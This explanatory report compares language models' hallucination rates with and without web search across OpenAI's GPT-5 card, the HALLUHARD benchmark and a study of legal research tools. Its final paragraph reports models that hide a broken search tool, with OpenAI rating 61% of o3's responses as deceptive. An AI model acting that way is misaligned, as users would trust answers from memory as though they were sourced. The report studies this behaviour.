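OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the company's models with and without web browsing on prompts from two public tests. LongFact covers detailed answers about broad concepts or particular things, such as a person or a place, and FActScore covers biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure.

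The error rates below are the share of claims that were wrong. They come from two OpenAI charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and it replaced o3.

| Topic | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
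|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Particular things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing lowered every rate. It helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors for both models. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays, since biographies contain many such facts. Broad concepts appear in so much training text that gpt-5-thinking made few mistakes about them even without browsing, and browsing prevented only about four errors per thousand claims.

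On all three sets of prompts, gpt-5-thinking without browsing had a lower error rate than the older o3 with browsing, so switching to the newer model reduced errors more than adding browsing to o3 did.

OpenAI was testing its own products, and o3 graded its own answers along with the others. For a related test, OpenAI compared a similar grader with people, and they agreed on 75% of claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. Even so, a grader this uncertain cannot reliably measure a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Grading errors are much less likely to explain the fall from 24.2% to 5.7%.

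Search makes a larger difference on short questions with a single, easily found answer. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking without web access got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for the same model with search, which leaves hardly any room for improvement because about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong. The two accuracy figures come from separate evaluations, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

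### HALLUHARD's harder questions

Fan and colleagues created the HALLUHARD test because models with search had nearly mastered tests like SimpleQA. HALLUHARD has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model reads the conversation so far and writes follow-up questions, for a total of three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

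One research question is how survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, handles cases where the event has not been observed. Half of the papers behind the research questions are well known, with more than 1,000 citations each, and half have between 5 and 30. One coding question is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of synchronising computers.

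For law, research and medicine, a program extracts the claims that have citations and samples up to five from each answer. The judge searches for the cited source and reads its text, including text in PDFs. It searches again if it needs more evidence, then decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

For coding, the judge checks the whole answer for software packages and functions that do not exist. An answer fails if it contains even one, such as `read_jsonl` in pandas, a popular Python library that has no such function.

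Fan and colleagues checked the judge against two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% about content. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of decisions about references and 92.5% about content. The claims came from only ten answers, all about research papers, so the judge's accuracy in law and medicine is less certain.

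To limit costs, the researchers used only 100 of the questions in each field except coding. They tested two models both with and without search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
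| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average fabrication rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But these averages combine rates measured per claim with coding rates measured per answer. When coding is excluded, search lowers the average from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

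Both models' rates fell most in research or medicine. The medical questions resemble written exam questions. One is about how drugs called protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer. The answers are in published guidelines, including those from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. With search, Opus still failed on more than a quarter of its cited medical claims, and GPT-5.2-thinking on almost half.

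These results measure how well a model reports medical guidance, not whether doctors who use it treat patients better. In Goodell and colleagues' test, purpose-built calculators reduced errors more than retrieved text did, so retrieved text is not always the most useful aid in medicine.

### Where search made no clear difference

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose by 2.1 points in law, and Opus's rose by 3.3 points in coding. Both changes could be due to chance. Given the number of claims and answers, a difference would have to be about 3.5 points in law or 5 points in coding to make chance an unlikely explanation, and larger still if errors cluster in the same conversations.

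Changing the reasoning effort also shifted GPT-5.2's fabrication rate on legal questions by more than 2.1 points. Without search, the rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The evidence therefore suggests that search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with law, but does not show that search did harm.

Most of the rise in Opus's fabrication rate in coding came from Elixir, one of the less common languages in the test, where the rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell in all four languages, including from 30.0% to 11.3% in Python. Search can evidently prevent many invented functions, so Opus's result may reflect how it used its search tool.

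Without search, both models had much lower fabrication rates in law than in research or medicine, possibly because textbooks and other court decisions discuss important cases so often. Search may therefore have less room to improve the rates in law. A legal citation also fails if it has the right case but the wrong year, court or page, and a web search may easily find the case without supplying the exact page.

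### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues reported reference failures and content failures separately for the research questions. Search reduced reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

These figures overlap, because a claim with an invented source usually fails on content as well. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that does not support them:

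| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | Right reference, supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search gave GPT-5.2-thinking many more correct references, but it hardly changed the share of claims that cited a real paper that did not support them, which stayed at almost half.

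Fan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links in their search results. A model might therefore have described the details of a paper after seeing only its title and a short extract. The researchers also suggest that models learn titles more easily than contents during training, because many websites repeat a paper's title but few reproduce its text.

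The choice of sources probably explains part of Claude Opus's lower fabrication rate. It cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and more likely to state a general claim plainly, but it would be less useful to someone who needs the original research.

The fall in these rates may also overstate how many false claims search prevented. Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory, so it might describe a statistical method correctly but attach the wrong paper. The judge would count that claim as hallucinated, but would pass the same claim if search supplied the right paper.

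### Errors repeated in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes because each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far. For the research questions, they counted how many wrong references from the first answers reappeared later. Without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%) and GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152 (12.5%). Opus repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

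Repetition can therefore explain only part of the rise, especially for Opus. Later questions may also have been harder. In law, the researchers told the questioning model to ask specific follow-ups focused on precedents, cases or principles, and models get details wrong more often than anything else.

In coding conversations, by contrast, fabrication rates were lower in later turns. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to one function or one error, which left the model fewer opportunities to invent packages. Longer conversations are therefore not always less reliable. But if the first answer contains a bad citation, starting a new conversation at least keeps that citation out of the model's input.

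### Why one test finds 1% and another 30%

With search, gpt-5-thinking made errors in about 1% of its claims in OpenAI's long-answer tests, while the best system in HALLUHARD had a rate of 30%. The models differ, but the tests probably account for most of the gap. LongFact and FActScore cover subjects that many websites describe well, while HALLUHARD is designed to test details that appear in few places.

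In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real, obscure artworks and research papers, such as the dimensions of a painting shown at a local gallery. They also asked about works they had invented. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that models learn just enough about an obscure work during training to attempt an answer, but too little to get it right.

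The two tests also define an error differently. OpenAI's grader checks whether a claim is true, whereas HALLUHARD's judge checks whether the cited source supports it:

| Claim in an answer | OpenAI's test | HALLUHARD |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the cited source supports it | Correct | Supported |
| True, but the cited source does not mention it | Correct | Hallucinated |
| False, but the cited source makes the same mistake | Error | Supported |
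| False, with no citation | Error | Not counted |

The claim about the Harbour Bridge's deck, which was true but cited the wrong source, would pass OpenAI's test and fail HALLUHARD. HALLUHARD's judge also fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, so long, detailed claims have more ways to fail. Researchers could run both graders on the same answers to find out how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the grading.

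Ordinary use falls somewhere between the two tests. Another chart in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers prompts representative of real conversations. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims, several times its rate on the public tests with browsing. The grader counted both minor and major errors.

The error rate per claim can also be much lower than the rate per answer. In the same test, the average answer contained 7.2 correct claims out of about 7.5. If errors occurred independently, an error rate of 4.5% per claim would leave at least one error in about 29% of answers. Most of those answers would have only minor errors, since 4.8% of all answers contained a major one.

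### Legal research products

Companies that sell legal research tools have claimed that retrieval nearly eliminates hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* tested this claim in spring 2024 by putting 202 questions to three of these products and to GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. The researchers publicly registered the questions beforehand, so they could not choose questions to suit the results, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

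| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 17% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they gave fewer direct answers. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate but gave fewer than a third as many accurate answers.

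Westlaw's high error rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers that long and kept its own error rate per word, about 26% of them would contain an error. That would account for roughly half of the gap between the two products.

In many of the errors, the products misdescribed real decisions. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which had held the opposite. Another of its answers described Nebraska's supreme court reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, it returned a real case that a different judge had decided.

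The study does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but it also has its own checks and instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This made its answers easier to compare with the products' but may have encouraged it to guess. The comparison could therefore overstate the benefit of retrieval.

HALLUHARD took many of its legal questions from this study, but the rates are not comparable. Lexis+ AI's 17% is a share of answers, while the 33.0% for Opus with search is a share of claims. The legal products have also had more than two years to improve since the test.

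### Results from newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) makes a more recent comparison, but on a different task. It tested how well five Qwen3 models could find and correct errors in texts that might contain fabricated claims. In one case, the error was attributing the operating system webOS to Samsung instead of LG.

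Adding web search results made the models better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and they gave fewer uncertain responses. The strongest models improved only slightly. Weaker models improved more, but some still did worse with search than the best models did without it. In OpenAI's biography results, browsing similarly removed 18.5 errors per hundred claims for o3 but only 2.7 for gpt-5-thinking. Search has fewer errors to correct when a model already gives mostly correct answers without it.

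*LongSearchEval* (2026) tested newer models on questions that require long web searches. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest answer precision, at 68.3%, followed by GPT-6-Luna-Pro at 67.4%. Grok 4.20 listed the most web addresses, about 14 per answer, but did not lead on quality. These scores are for models with search, so they don't show how the same models would have done without it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test based on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake a user had flagged. Error rates on the test are much higher than in ordinary use because earlier models had already failed in these conversations. The test also does not separate the effect of search from that of the model.

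The card does include a test in which OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a search but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In an earlier test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. If a model does not mention that its search failed, the user may trust an answer from memory as though the model had looked it up.
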